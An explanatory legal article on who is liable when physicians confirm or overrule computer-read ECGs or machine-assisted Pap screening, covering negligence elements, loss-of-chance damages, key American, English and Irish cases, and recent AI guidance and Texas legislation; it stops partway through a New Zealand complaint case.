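# Physician liability for errors in computer-read ECGs and machine-assisted cervical cytology

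## What happens when a physician confirms a machine reading, and what must an injured patient prove?

An electrocardiogram (ECG or EKG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Cervical cytology, better known as the Pap test, is the microscopic examination of cells from the cervix for cancer or precancerous changes. A computer prints a diagnosis on most ECGs, and many laboratories use an imager, which scans a cervical slide and selects parts of it for a person to examine. The computer's diagnosis or the imager's selection is the machine reading. A physician or laboratory then issues the final report, and if that report is wrong and the patient is harmed, someone may have to pay damages.

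Ordinary negligence law mostly determines who pays. Most of this law is American, with some important decisions from Ireland and England. Judges have rarely ruled on a physician who confirmed a machine's incorrect reading, but they have often ruled on physicians and laboratories that misread tests. Much in those cases depends on who looked at the tracing or slide, and when.

### An ECG, from recording to signature

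Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain and a technician records an ECG. The software measures the tracing (heart rate, the size of the waves, the intervals between them), applies its diagnostic rules and prints an unconfirmed statement such as "normal ECG" or "inferior infarct". The American Heart Association recommends recording the ECG within 10 minutes of arrival and having a clinician screen it immediately, because ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a kind of heart attack that shows on the tracing, needs urgent treatment.

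Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage*, describe how one large academic hospital in Massachusetts handled triage ECGs between 2018 and 2021. Staff took each ECG straight to an attending emergency physician. It then went into the chart, where the treating clinician could read it again at the bedside. The tracing also went to a hospital server, where a cardiologist reviewed it and entered the final interpretation. That cardiologist is the confirming physician, and the cardiologist's own examination of the tracing is the over-read.

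The researchers collected 2,275 tracings that the machine had called "normal" or "otherwise normal". Cardiologists disagreed with the machine on 74 of them, or 3.3%. None of the 74 was a STEMI, and none of the 2,275 patients had a final diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. This is good evidence for the reliability of one program's "normal" readings at one hospital. The researchers did not collect the roughly 60% of triage tracings there that the machine called borderline or abnormal, so the results don't show how accurate those readings were.

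A cardiologist may sign the reading after the patient has gone home. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, accounted for this in a payment rule that took effect in 1996. The rule, reproduced in the American College of Emergency Physicians' *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations*, distinguishes a reading made during treatment from one made hours or days after the patient has left. In it, Medicare also warns hospitals that it may regard their "official interpretation" as being "for quality control and liability purposes only".

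The billing manual of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, distinguishes a "review" of a test from an "interpretation and report". An emergency physician who writes "EKG-normal" in the chart has done a review, which the fee for the visit already covers. An interpretation and report includes findings, relevant clinical issues and any available comparison, and Medicare generally pays for only one per test. In the manual's example, a radiologist reports on a chest X-ray two days after it was taken. If the emergency physician has already billed for a proper report, Medicare treats the radiologist's reading as quality control for the hospital and denies the claim. The same policy covers ECGs. These billing categories do not set the standard of care, and a patient can still sue over a report that Medicare declined to pay for.

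Physicians changed the machine's text when confirming 31.3% of 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, according to *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025). The rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, as newer versions of the software came in. Physicians deleted the machine's finding of "anterior infarct" 44.6% of the time.

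The study counted any difference in wording as a change, so 31.3% is not an error rate. An unchanged report does not show whether the physician studied the tracing and agreed with the machine or signed without examining it carefully enough to catch an error. The study also excluded reports that no physician had reviewed. Stanley (2025) reports that some centers in the United Kingdom no longer ask a clinician to interpret ECGs that the machine reads as normal.

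### A cervical slide, from imager to report

The main reader of a cervical slide is usually not a physician. The imager scans the slide and selects fields of view for a cytotechnologist to examine under the microscope. If the fields look unremarkable, she can report the slide as negative, and often nobody else will look at it. If she sees something suspicious, she examines the whole slide. The FDA (2016), which regulates medical devices in the United States, reported that it had approved two such semi-automated systems, including the ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003.

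Federal rules cap manual screening at 100 slides in a working day of at least eight hours, and the supervising pathologist must set each screener's individual limit based on performance. For slides read with an imager, the FDA counts a review of the selected fields alone as half a slide, a full manual review as one, and both together as one and a half. A screener who reviews only the selected fields on 80 slides and examines another 40 both ways has reached the ceiling (40 plus 60) after 120 slides. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026), a document of proposed revisions, provides for an assessment of each screener at least every six months, and every three months during a screener's first year with an imager.

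Abnormal slides go to a pathologist, who examines them and signs the report. For negative slides, federal rules require the laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of cases as quality control, which either a pathologist or a suitably experienced screener can do. So for as many as nine in ten negative slides, the first screener may be the only person who looked. The standards of the New York State Department of Health (2016) require the report to disclose that the laboratory used a semi-automated method.

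A physician's signature on a report can mislead. Gatter (2003), in *Pap test perils*, describes a laboratory that processed about 18,000 Pap tests a year with two screeners. Every report carried a pathologist's signature, even if the pathologist had never seen the slide. By contrast, when Medicare's officials responded in the 1996 rule to a complaint that physicians were leaving emergency X-rays to nurses and students, they said a physician could not provide a written interpretation without personally viewing the film. People likewise take the signature on an ECG to imply that a physician looked at it.

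This affects whom an injured patient can accuse, and of what. If a signed ECG misses a plain abnormality, the confirming physician either overlooked it or signed without looking properly, and either would be hard to explain in court. The pathologist named on a negative Pap report may not have read the slide at all. Gatter notes that a patient will generally not succeed in suing such a pathologist for misreading the slide, but can sue over poor supervision, hiring or procedures, or under the law of agency for the screener's mistake.

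That last route is vicarious liability, which is liability for another person's negligence because of one's relationship with that person, usually as employer. A careful employer is still liable if an employee was negligent while doing her job. Independent contractors, including many hospital physicians, usually fall outside the rule, although an American court may still hold a hospital liable if the hospital presented the physician to patients as its own. Nobody is vicariously liable for an imager, since a device cannot be negligent, so the patient has to identify a person or company whose negligence led to the error.

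### The four elements of negligence

To win, the patient (or the family, if the patient has died) must prove a duty, a breach, causation and damage, ordinarily by showing that each is more likely than not.

Duty means that the defendant owed the patient care. This is seldom in doubt for a treating clinician, but it requires more argument for a cardiologist who never met the patient and signed the tracing the next morning.

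Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is the care that a reasonably competent professional in the same field would have given in the circumstances. A court compares an emergency physician with other emergency physicians, and a screener with other screeners. The circumstances include how much time the reader had, what the reader knew about the patient, whether an earlier tracing was available for comparison, and the machine reading itself.

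In England, under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors disagree. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that a judge may reject such an opinion if it lacks a logical basis. Many American states similarly protect doctors who follow a practice accepted by a respectable minority of practitioners.

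Jurors cannot read an ECG or a Pap slide, so expert witnesses have to tell them what a competent reader would have seen. Each side normally brings its own experts. A wrong reading is not negligent by itself, so the patient's expert must give the correct reading and also testify that a competent reader, working carefully, could not have made the same mistake.

Competent readers make many mistakes in cytology. According to figures Gatter cites, a Pap test detects 70 to 80% of high-grade lesions, so a single test will falsely reassure two to three of every ten women who have one. In some of these cases the abnormal cells never reached the slide, so the reader made no error. Readers also disagree with each other. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. One study Gatter cites found a kappa of 0.172 for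 low-grade lesions and 0.712 for higher grades. An expert's testimony that any competent screener would have caught the abnormality is therefore weak for a low-grade lesion and much more credible for clusters of malignant cells.

Hindsight bias makes these cases harder to judge. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and an expert who knows that the patient had cancer will find it easier to see cancer on the old slide. In the lawsuit at the center of Gatter's article, university pathologists who already knew the biopsy result re-read three slides and gave each a more serious diagnosis than the laboratory had. They called two malignant without reservation and found mild or moderate dysplasia (abnormal cells that are not yet cancer) on the third. Gatter, who is writing for pathologists who fear lawsuits, doubts that they would have been so certain if they had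 seen the slides in their routine work. The laboratory's own pathologists also conceded on review that they should not have passed one of the slides as negative, but by then they too knew the diagnosis. A fairer test would mix the disputed slide into routine work and see whether readers who know nothing of the case flag it.

### Causation, and the lost chance

The patient must also show that a correct reading would have made a difference, so the order of events in each workflow matters. A cardiologist who carelessly confirms a wrong "normal" at 9 a.m. causes no harm if the patient died at home at 3 a.m., but may cause great harm if she is still alive and a phone call could bring her back for treatment. The laboratory in Gatter's case similarly argued that misreading the patient's last slide caused no delay, because her doctors had ordered a biopsy almost at once.

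Most disputes are less clear-cut, because a correct reading would only have improved the patient's odds. The woman in that case had advanced cervical cancer when she was diagnosed, and her estimated chance of surviving five years was 20 to 25%. Her side argued that an accurate reading three years earlier would have given her a chance of 90% or more.

Suppose a missed finding leaves a patient with a 25% chance of survival, she dies, and a court would value her death at $1 million. A correct reading would have raised her chance to 90% in one case but only to 35% in another.

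| Rule | Correct reading would have meant 90% | Correct reading would have meant 35% |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Loss of chance | $650,000 | $100,000 |

Under the traditional all-or-nothing rule, the family must show that she would probably have lived without the error. They recover full damages if her chance of survival would have been 90%, but nothing if it would have been 35%, because she would probably have died anyway. This holds even if the reader was grossly careless. A loss-of-chance rule treats the lost chance of survival as the injury. The court subtracts her chance after the error from her chance without it (a difference of 65 points in the first case and 10 in the second) and awards that percentage of full damages. Many courts that accept this rule apply it only when the patient's initial chance was below 50%, and still award full damages in cases like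 the first.

The subtraction is a little crude. Suppose 100 patients have a missed finding in the first case. Seventy-five die, and 65 of those would have lived with a correct reading (assuming that the 25 survivors would have lived either way). If a patient has died, the probability that the error killed her is therefore 65 out of 75, or about 87%. In the second case it is 10 out of 75, or about 13%. If only the families of the dead sue, awards of 65% and 10% total less than the harm done. Under the all-or-nothing rule, families receive too much in the first case and nothing for the ten avoidable deaths in the second.

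The rule depends on where the patient lives. American states are divided. The highest court of Massachusetts adopted loss of chance in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a case of late-diagnosed stomach cancer. In England, the House of Lords rejected it in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a delay in diagnosing lymphoma had cut a man's chance of cure from 42% to 25%. He lost because he would probably have died of the disease even without the doctor's mistake. About six weeks earlier, in *Philp v Ryan* (2004), the Irish Supreme Court had allowed damages for the lost opportunity of earlier treatment to a man whose doctors had diagnosed his prostate cancer months late.

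## Is there a legal duty to over-read an ECG, and who owes it?

When physicians speak of a duty to over-read an ECG, they usually mean that a competent doctor examines the tracing and does not just accept the machine reading. Lawyers use "duty" more narrowly, to mean that a particular doctor owed a particular patient care. A judge normally decides whether that duty existed, while a jury decides, after hearing experts, how a careful doctor would have handled the tracing. Over-reading is therefore mostly an indirect legal obligation. A physician who owes the patient care falls short by not looking at the tracing if competent physicians in that position look at it themselves.

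In *Stanley v. McCarver* (2004), a case about a chest X-ray, the lower court relied on an ethical opinion of the American Medical Association and standards of the American College of Radiology to hold that a radiologist must report abnormalities directly to the patient if no referring physician is available. The Arizona Supreme Court refused to derive a duty from those documents, because doing so "conflates the existence of a duty with the standard of care". Professional standards can help a jury decide what a careful reader would have done, but they do not by themselves make a physician liable.

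### Professional statements and device labels

Cardiologists have long insisted on over-reading. At Weill Cornell Medical Center, they checked 4,297 consecutive ECGs and revised the computer's reading of the heart rhythm on 13.2% of them, according to NewYork-Presbyterian (2005). Patients with pacemakers accounted for nearly half of the errors, and the rate without them was 7.8%. The program also called 10% of abnormal rhythms normal. Paul Kligfield, the study's senior author, concluded that over-reading "remains mandatory". This was a medical opinion about the software of the time, not a statement of a legal requirement.

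His view was common. A 2017 review in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms*, called confirmation by an experienced reader essential and noted that published reports had repeatedly recommended it. A patient's expert can cite such statements to show that competent physicians do not rely on the printout alone.

A defense expert could cite *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of the evidence on training and accuracy, which found that most recommendations about competence in reading ECGs came from expert consensus rather than from trials that measured patient outcomes. The expert could also point to the British centers that no longer ask a clinician to read "normal" ECGs. In England, the *Bolam* test might protect a doctor who followed that practice.

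Device labels carry similar weight. Makers of ECG machines commonly instruct users to have a physician review the machine reading, and the printout is usually marked "unconfirmed". American courts have more experience with drug labels. In *Ramon v. Farr* (1989), the Utah Supreme Court held that a drug's package insert may be evidence of the standard of care but does not set it. By the same reasoning, an ECG maker's instructions would help a patient's case but would not decide it. A jury might also discount them a little, since a manufacturer has its own reasons for telling physicians to check everything.

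### What medical boards can demand

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national association of the boards that license and discipline physicians, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The statement makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and treats "failure to apply human judgement to any output of AI" as a violation of professional duties. A physician should be able to give a reason for following the tool and should write down the reason for departing from it.

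An ECG program that applies rules written by people may not be AI as FSMB describes it, since its statement explains AI mainly through machine learning. This probably makes little difference, because the statement presents the physician's responsibility as the same one that already applies to any tool used in health care. Signing a computer reading without examining the ECG carefully enough to catch the machine's error would be hard to reconcile with that responsibility.

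The statement is stricter than negligence law in one respect. It warns that a physician who follows an AI recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. An unharmed patient cannot win damages, but a medical board can discipline a physician for careless practice that harmed nobody.

However, JD Supra, which publishes lawyers' commentary, describes the statement as nonbinding guidance from a body that represents 71 boards, each with its own authority over physicians. Some boards have used its language. The New Mexico Medical Board (2025), for example, announced that it would continue to hold licensees responsible for the care they provide, including care that involves AI. FSMB (2026) has since asked a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines on regulating AI, especially tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision.

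### Texas Senate Bill 1188

Texas came close to directly requiring practitioners by statute to review a machine's output. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* originally provided that a practitioner who used AI for diagnosis "shall review all information obtained through the artificial intelligence process". The practitioner would have had to complete this review before entering anything in the electronic record, to ensure that the information was accurate for the particular patient.

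A House amendment that the Texas Legislature kept in the final act replaced this with conditions. Since September 1, 2025, a practitioner may use AI for diagnosis if the practitioner stays within the scope of the license, no other law forbids that use, and the practitioner reviews all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also tell patients about the use of AI.

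The change weakened the requirement. The board's rule, as the Harris County Medical Society's *Medical Records* summarizes it, calls for a complete, contemporaneous and legible account of each encounter and lists what the record must include. A chart could be complete, timely and legible and still repeat a wrong ECG reading. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) interprets the act more broadly, as essentially requiring a provider to review any AI-generated record or recommendation and make the final medical decision. That may well be good advice, but the review requirement in the enacted text applies to records.

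It is unclear whether these requirements cover ECGs, because the act does not define artificial intelligence. If an ordinary ECG program counts as AI, its printed diagnosis plausibly becomes a record created with AI once it enters the chart. The physician would then have to review it and tell every patient who had an ECG that AI was involved. It would be surprising if legislators had intended this, since computers have interpreted heart rhythms since the mid-1970s, but the act has no exception for older software.

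The act leaves enforcement to the attorney general and the licensing agencies. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one and $250,000 if the violator knowingly used patients' information for financial gain. An agency can take disciplinary action, including suspending or revoking a license, after three or more violations. The act does not provide for suits by patients. A patient's lawyer could still argue that a violation is evidence of negligence, but a Texas court would have to decide whether a statute about electronic records was meant to be used that way.

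The law remains in force. The 2026 text of the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* lists only the original enactment in its history. Brockway, in *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, written for a Texas malpractice insurer, describes the rules as currently in effect. The Texas Medical Board's *Rule Changes Effective September 3, 2026* (2026) cover matters such as continuing education and X-ray technician training, and none explains how a physician should review an AI-generated record.

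### Diggs v. Arizona Cardiologists

Statements, labels and statutes are all written on the assumption that some physician is responsible for the patient. When several physicians look at the same tracing, courts have to decide which of them owed the patient a duty of care. The most important American decision on this question in an ECG case is *Diggs v. Arizona Cardiologists, Ltd* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2000).

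On the morning of July 17, 1996, paramedics brought Cynthia Diggs to the emergency department of St. Luke's Medical Center with severe chest pain. The emergency physician, Paul Johnson, examined her and ordered an ECG and an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The ECG machine indicated a heart attack, but Johnson thought her symptoms suggested pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He could not interpret echocardiograms, and he wanted a cardiologist to confirm his reading of the ECG because it conflicted with the machine's.

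Johnson noticed Ruben Valdez, the head of the hospital's cardiology department, visiting another patient. Valdez was not on call. Johnson briefly described Diggs's history and the results of his examination, and Valdez looked at the ECG. Valdez agreed that Diggs could go home with an anti-inflammatory drug and see her family doctor, and he offered to see her himself in ten days.

Diggs left at about 1 p.m. and died about three hours later. Another cardiologist then gave the tests the "official" interpretation that the hospital required for all such tests. It confirmed that the machine had been right and that Diggs had been having a heart attack while she was in the emergency department.

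Her family sued Johnson, the hospital's companies, Valdez and his practices. The trial judge dismissed the claims against Valdez, ruling that he had no physician-patient relationship with her and so owed her no duty. Johnson and the hospital settled. The family appealed the dismissal, and the Arizona Court of Appeals reversed it, holding that a physician can owe a duty of reasonable care without an express physician-patient relationship.

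The court gave two main reasons. First, of the two doctors, only Valdez had the expertise to interpret the echocardiogram and rule out a heart attack from the ECG, and only he could admit Diggs to the hospital. Second, the court applied section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law. Under that section, a person who undertakes a service, paid or unpaid, that he should recognize as necessary to protect someone else must perform it with reasonable care. This duty applies if carelessness would increase the danger or if the harm comes from someone's reliance on the service.

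Valdez's testimony weakened his defense. He knew that the machine had indicated a heart attack. He conceded that nothing in the ECG, the history or the examination ruled one out, and that he would have ordered a cardiac enzyme test if he had regarded Diggs as his patient. He also acknowledged that Johnson had relied on what Valdez called his "curbside consult".

Valdez argued that imposing a duty would discourage doctors from asking each other for informal advice. The judges replied that a doctor who merely acts as a resource, like a textbook, would generally owe no duty, because the treating physician remains free to use or ignore the advice. In their view, Johnson was "not free to accept or reject" what Valdez told him. That is somewhat overstated, since Johnson could presumably have ordered the enzyme test or called the cardiologist on duty. But he had asked Valdez, a specialist, a question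 he could not settle himself, and Valdez had looked at the tracing and answered it.

The court decided only that Valdez owed a duty. It sent the case back for a jury to consider whether he had been negligent and whether better advice would have saved Diggs. The ruling did not concern the cardiologist who officially interpreted the tests, correctly but too late to help.

*Diggs* has held up well in Arizona. In 2004 the Arizona Supreme Court expressly agreed that a duty can exist without a formal physician-patient relationship, but added that the chance to prevent harm is not enough by itself to create one. Snell & Wilmer's *Arizona Holds No Duty by Manufacturer in Secondary Asbestos Exposure Case* explains that the same court later limited negligence duties, in *Quiroz v. Alcoa*, to those arising from a special relationship or public policy. The part of *Diggs* that depends on Valdez's undertaking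 should still hold after *Quiroz*, since the court had already listed undertakings among the sources of a special relationship. MICA's *Does Reviewing Potential Patients' Medical Records Create Legal Duties*, an insurer's guide for physicians, treats *Diggs* as an early step in a progressive expansion of physicians' duties in the state.

### Physicians who never met the patient

Courts elsewhere have often reached similar results while keeping the requirement of a physician-patient relationship. They find that the relationship was implied.

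The facts of *Bovara v. St. Francis Hospital* (Illinois Appellate Court, 1998) are the closest to a routine ECG over-read, although the test was an angiogram, an X-ray film of the heart's arteries. Albert Bovara's cardiologist was not trained to read angiograms, so he passed the film to two colleagues who were. They sent word that Bovara was a candidate for angioplasty, a procedure to open a blocked artery, and he died while another colleague was performing it. The two readers had written no report and sent no bill, and neither had met Bovara before the procedure. They argued that they had only given an informal opinion.

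The Illinois Appellate Court held that a jury could find that the two cardiologists who read Bovara's film owed a duty of care. It distinguished an earlier case in which a doctor who took a phone call at home and suggested a test owed no duty. Cardiologists who interpret a patient's test results are providing a service to the patient, as radiologists and pathologists do, and these two knew or should have known that their colleague could not read the film himself. There was also evidence that they discussed Bovara's history and took part in the decision to operate, so the case does not quite establish that reading a film is always enough to create a duty.

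In the Tennessee Court of Appeals case *Kelley v. Cage* (2002), the physician was connected to the patient through his medical practice. Lillie Kelley had survived a heart attack in April 1999 under the care of William Fleet, a cardiologist. In June she went to an emergency department with the same symptoms. Her ECG showed no acute changes and her enzymes were normal, but the emergency physician knew that one of her coronary arteries was partly blocked, and he telephoned Fleet. He reached John Cage, another member of the practice, who had never heard of Kelley. The emergency physician read him the report on her artery word for word, and Cage agreed that she could go home with a follow-up appointment. She died a week later.

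The emergency physician testified that he would have admitted her if Cage had suggested it, but the trial judge dismissed the claim because Kelley had not knowingly sought Cage's help and he had not knowingly accepted her as a patient. The Tennessee Court of Appeals reversed, reasoning that a physician-patient relationship can be implied, that Kelley was already a patient of the practice, and that Cage was apparently covering for Fleet. The court did not decide whether Cage's advice had been reasonable, but said he might well prevail on that question.

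California has been less receptive. In the California Court of Appeal's *McCurry v. Singh* (2024), an emergency physician believed Carol McCurry was probably having a heart attack and needed a cardiac catheterization, which his hospital could not perform. Inder Singh, the on-call cardiologist at another hospital, first agreed that she needed it, but decided she was not a candidate after hearing about her other conditions. He offered to consult if an intensive-care doctor accepted her transfer, but she died before the transfer.

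McCurry's children relied on *Diggs*, but the California Court of Appeal said that case "does not square with California law", under which the duty comes from the physician-patient relationship and not from general policies about preventing harm. The court found that Singh had no such relationship with McCurry because he had never examined her, treated her or advised her doctors. The finding that he never advised her doctors is debatable, since he gave her doctor an opinion about the procedure, which the court treated as a reason for declining to treat her.

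A California cardiologist who confirms ECGs may still owe the patients a duty. *McCurry* also describes the relationship in a hospital as one between the patient and the doctors who examine, diagnose or treat her, and a cardiologist who issues a final ECG report takes part in diagnosis. A defense lawyer would cite the court's other formulation, that no relationship arises if a doctor does not affirmatively treat or directly advise the patient. The first argument seems stronger because the hospital or the treating clinician asks for the reading on the patient's behalf, but *McCurry* does not decide the point.

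The reader's duty is different if he works for someone other than the patient. Thomas Ervin applied for life insurance in 1985 and had an ECG as part of the insurer's examination. Norman Knee, the insurer's medical director, read it. Ervin died of a heart attack less than a month later, and his widow alleged that the tracing showed an earlier heart attack that Knee had either missed or failed to mention. In *Ervin v. American Guardian Life Assur* (1988), the Pennsylvania Superior Court held that Knee owed Ervin no duty to discover the problem or tell him about it. The widow could not rely on Section 324A because Knee had read the ECG only to advise the company whether Ervin was a good risk.

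Arizona no longer limits the duty that way. *Stanley v. McCarver* involved a radiologist working on behalf of a prospective employer. Osborn Maledon's *Ritchie v. Krasner* (2009) summarizes a later case about a doctor hired to perform an independent medical examination. The jury awarded $5 million and assigned the doctor 28.5% of the fault, and the state's appeals court upheld the verdict. An insurer's ECG reader therefore faces a much greater risk of liability in Arizona than Knee did in Philadelphia.

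### The treating clinician and the next morning's signature

In an ordinary hospital case, the treating clinician must decide what to do before any cardiologist signs the tracing, so a later over-read is a poor excuse for not looking at it. She has no legal duty to read it as well as a cardiologist would. If she can't resolve a worrying tracing, reasonable care may require her to ask someone who can, as Johnson did. Asking does not end her own responsibility, and the advice may be something a competent emergency physician would have questioned.

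The confirming physician has usually never seen the patient. But if a court reasons as the Arizona and Illinois courts did, he takes on a duty to read the ECG with reasonable care when he accepts the task of interpreting it. He may also have to act on what he finds. Suppose the machine printed "normal", the treating clinician agreed and sent the patient home, and the confirming cardiologist sees a heart attack on the tracing at 9 a.m. the next day. He can correct the report in a few seconds, but the correction won't help the patient if nobody opens the chart again.

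*Cardiology* (1993), part of Edward Richards's legal treatise *Law and the Physician*, takes a very broad view of the cardiologist's duty. It says that a cardiologist who reviews routine ECGs has a duty "to ensure that the results of the reading are acted on properly". The cardiologist should know whether the patient's drugs are appropriate to the findings and intervene if they are not, and a dangerous finding may require a full evaluation by the cardiologist. Richards thought this duty might go beyond what radiologists and pathologists owe, because cardiologists also treat patients. The passage cites no cases, and its publisher marks it as not updated.

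*Stanley v. McCarver* supports the main part of this claim, but not all of it. Robert McCarver, a radiologist, read Christine Stanley's chest X-ray to screen her for tuberculosis before she started a job. He noted a small nodule and other abnormalities and sent his report to the X-ray company, which forwarded it to the employer. The employer's policy was to notify applicants within 72 hours, but apparently nobody told Stanley. About ten months later, doctors diagnosed her with lung cancer.

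The Arizona Supreme Court held, four to one, that McCarver owed her a duty to act reasonably in reading the X-ray and reporting the results. It did not require him to ensure she received them. Jurors could find that he had done enough by notifying the X-ray company, and they could reduce his share of the fault because the employer had failed to pass the report on. Whether a reader must contact the patient directly depends on circumstances such as whether a treating physician is involved and whether the reader can find the patient. The dissenting chief justice would have imposed no duty on a doctor who only evaluated an X-ray for an employer.

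New Jersey is stricter. In *Reed v. Bojarski* (2001), which the Arizona Court of Appeals discussed in its earlier opinion in *Stanley v. McCarver*, the state's highest court called the duty to communicate with a patient found to be ill non-delegable. This means a doctor stays liable for the careful performance of that duty even after handing it to someone else, so a doctor who relied on the employer to tell the patient could still be liable if the employer failed to do so. The court reasoned that direct contact gives the patient the best chance of prompt treatment when many parties are involved.

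Both cases involved examinations for employers, where there may be no treating doctor to call, but a clinician nearly always orders a hospital ECG. The cardiologist can probably satisfy the duty in most cases by phoning that clinician, or whoever has taken over the shift, since that person knows the history and can call the patient back. If the cardiologist can't reach anyone, the argument for contacting the patient directly becomes much stronger.

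The treatise's further demands are harder to defend. In *Stanley*, the court found no evidence that McCarver had undertaken to diagnose anything other than tuberculosis, and it considered the scope of his task in deciding what reasonable care required. A cardiologist confirming a batch of tracings has not normally undertaken to review each patient's drugs or examine anyone. He should still report a danger visible on the tracing, such as a severely prolonged QT interval, which some drugs cause and which can lead to a fatal heart rhythm. If he or his practice is already treating the patient, as in *Kelley*, a court could reasonably expect more of him.

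None of these decisions involved a cardiologist who found a dangerous discrepancy while confirming a routine ECG, so the duty to report one rests on analogy with X-rays and consultations. Experts would have to address how quickly the cardiologist must act, which would depend on the finding. A missed STEMI requires an immediate phone call, but a corrected note about an old heart attack can usually wait until the patient's next appointment.

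## What happens when a physician follows a wrong ECG reading or overrules a right one?

A physician who owes the patient a duty of care can still defend his reading of the ECG. The final report is correct if he accepted a right machine reading or overruled a wrong one. Otherwise he has misread the tracing, and the evidence depends on how he erred. The printout matches his reading if he followed a wrong machine reading, but if he overruled a right one, the chart contains a printed warning that he rejected.

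No appellate ruling directly decides whether a physician who accepted a wrong ECG printout was negligent. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a case about heart-screening software, a claim that physicians should have questioned a mistaken "normal" result went forward to trial, but this was not a finding that they were careless. The other evidence comes mainly from settlements and decisions by New Zealand's patient complaints authority.

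Court decisions about medical software are scarce. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and Neel Guha, then a doctoral and law student there, searched tort cases (civil claims for injury) for decisions about software. They included conventional software as well as AI, and cases from outside health care, according to Stanford's Scope blog. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reports that they reviewed 803 cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries. These fell into three main groups: faulty software for managing care or resources, physicians' use of software to make decisions about patients, and malfunctioning software inside devices. A physician's use of a computer-read ECG belongs in the second group.

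*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) calls the signals from this case law "somewhat faint". The survey counted judicial decisions, so it would miss most cases that settled before a judge ruled. A more recent law-firm overview, HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, offers no new count and still draws on cases about older, non-AI decision tools.

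Mello and Guha also found that courts do not seem to distinguish AI from traditional software. A ruling about a new diagnostic model could therefore affect physicians who use an old ECG program, and vice versa.

### The machine is right and the physician agrees

Even when an ECG is read correctly, the patient can still sue over what the physicians did next. A New York trial judge dealt with such a case in February 2026 (McGrath, in *Holland v St. Francis Hosp* (2026)). Joel Holland, a 67-year-old cardiologist, went with chest pain to the hospital where he worked. His ECG at 9:01 a.m. was abnormal and showed a "possible lateral subendocardial injury", meaning possible damage to the inner layer of the heart muscle. The emergency team contacted cardiology at once, and a nurse practitioner had admitted him to a cardiologist's service by 9:22. He went into cardiac arrest early the next morning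 and again in the operating room, and he never regained consciousness after bypass surgery.

Both sides accepted that the ECG was abnormal, so the dispute was not about a machine reading. The estate's experts argued that the emergency physician should have given aspirin and acted on a raised level of troponin, a protein released into the blood by damaged heart muscle. They also argued that the surgeon should have reviewed the heart films that evening and that Holland needed closer monitoring overnight. In a case like this, the ECG mainly helps the patient show when the hospital knew of the danger.

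A physician who relies on a correct "normal" reading has a complete defense to a claim that the ECG was misread, but may still be liable for stopping testing. Some patients have a normal ECG early in a heart attack. A patient with typical symptoms may be able to prove that a competent physician would have repeated the ECG or ordered a troponin test.

### The machine is wrong and the physician agrees

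Here the patient must prove that a competent reader in the physician's position would have caught the abnormality and that catching it would have changed the outcome. Pointing out that the computer missed it too is a weak defense, because the physician had to check the computer's reading and the tracing is on the same page.

Physicians who use newer tools may have a better excuse. In her teaching slides, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello points out that when a model is opaque, a patient will struggle to prove that a clinician was unreasonable to accept its output. She gives the example of a nurse whose hospital uses a hypothetical program that scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis. The nurse cannot redo that calculation, but a cardiologist can see an ST elevation on the tracing without knowing how the ECG program works.

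Mello and Guha observe that AI performs differently in different groups of patients, which makes it hard to prove that a physician should have distrusted it for a particular patient. With ECGs, this is sometimes easy to prove because some of the program's weaknesses are well known. For example, pacemakers are a familiar source of computer errors, so a physician who accepted the computer's reading for a patient with a pacemaker without checking it would have little defense.

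He might say that his colleagues sign printouts the same way, which could help where the standard of care is what physicians customarily do. But as Mello explains, the standard in the 2024 *Restatement* on medical malpractice is competent care, and customary practice may fall short of it. It should be "no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care". Courts do not have to adopt a *Restatement*, but where they do, a department's habit of signing without looking would not protect any of its members.

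The defense is much stronger if the abnormality was subtle. The closest decided case comes from New Zealand, where a public no-fault scheme compensates injured patients and largely replaces malpractice suits. The Health and Disability Commissioner investigates complaints and decides whether the care met a code that requires "reasonable care and skill". The Commissioner's decisions help show what counts as careless, but they don't award damages or bind any American court.

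The Health and Disability Commissioner's *Case 00HDC06477* (2003) concerned a 43-year-old man who went to an emergency department on April 6, 2000, with pain in his chest, ear and neck. The ECG machine detected slight, non-specific ST depression in two leads and printed "otherwise normal ECG". A lead is one of the tracing's views of the heart, and ST depression can mean that the heart muscle is short of blood. The registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, also noticed the ST depression. He compared the tracing with one from 12 days earlier and saw no difference, and three blood markers of heart damage were normal. He diagnosed acid reflux and sent the man home, where the man died of a heart attack hours later.

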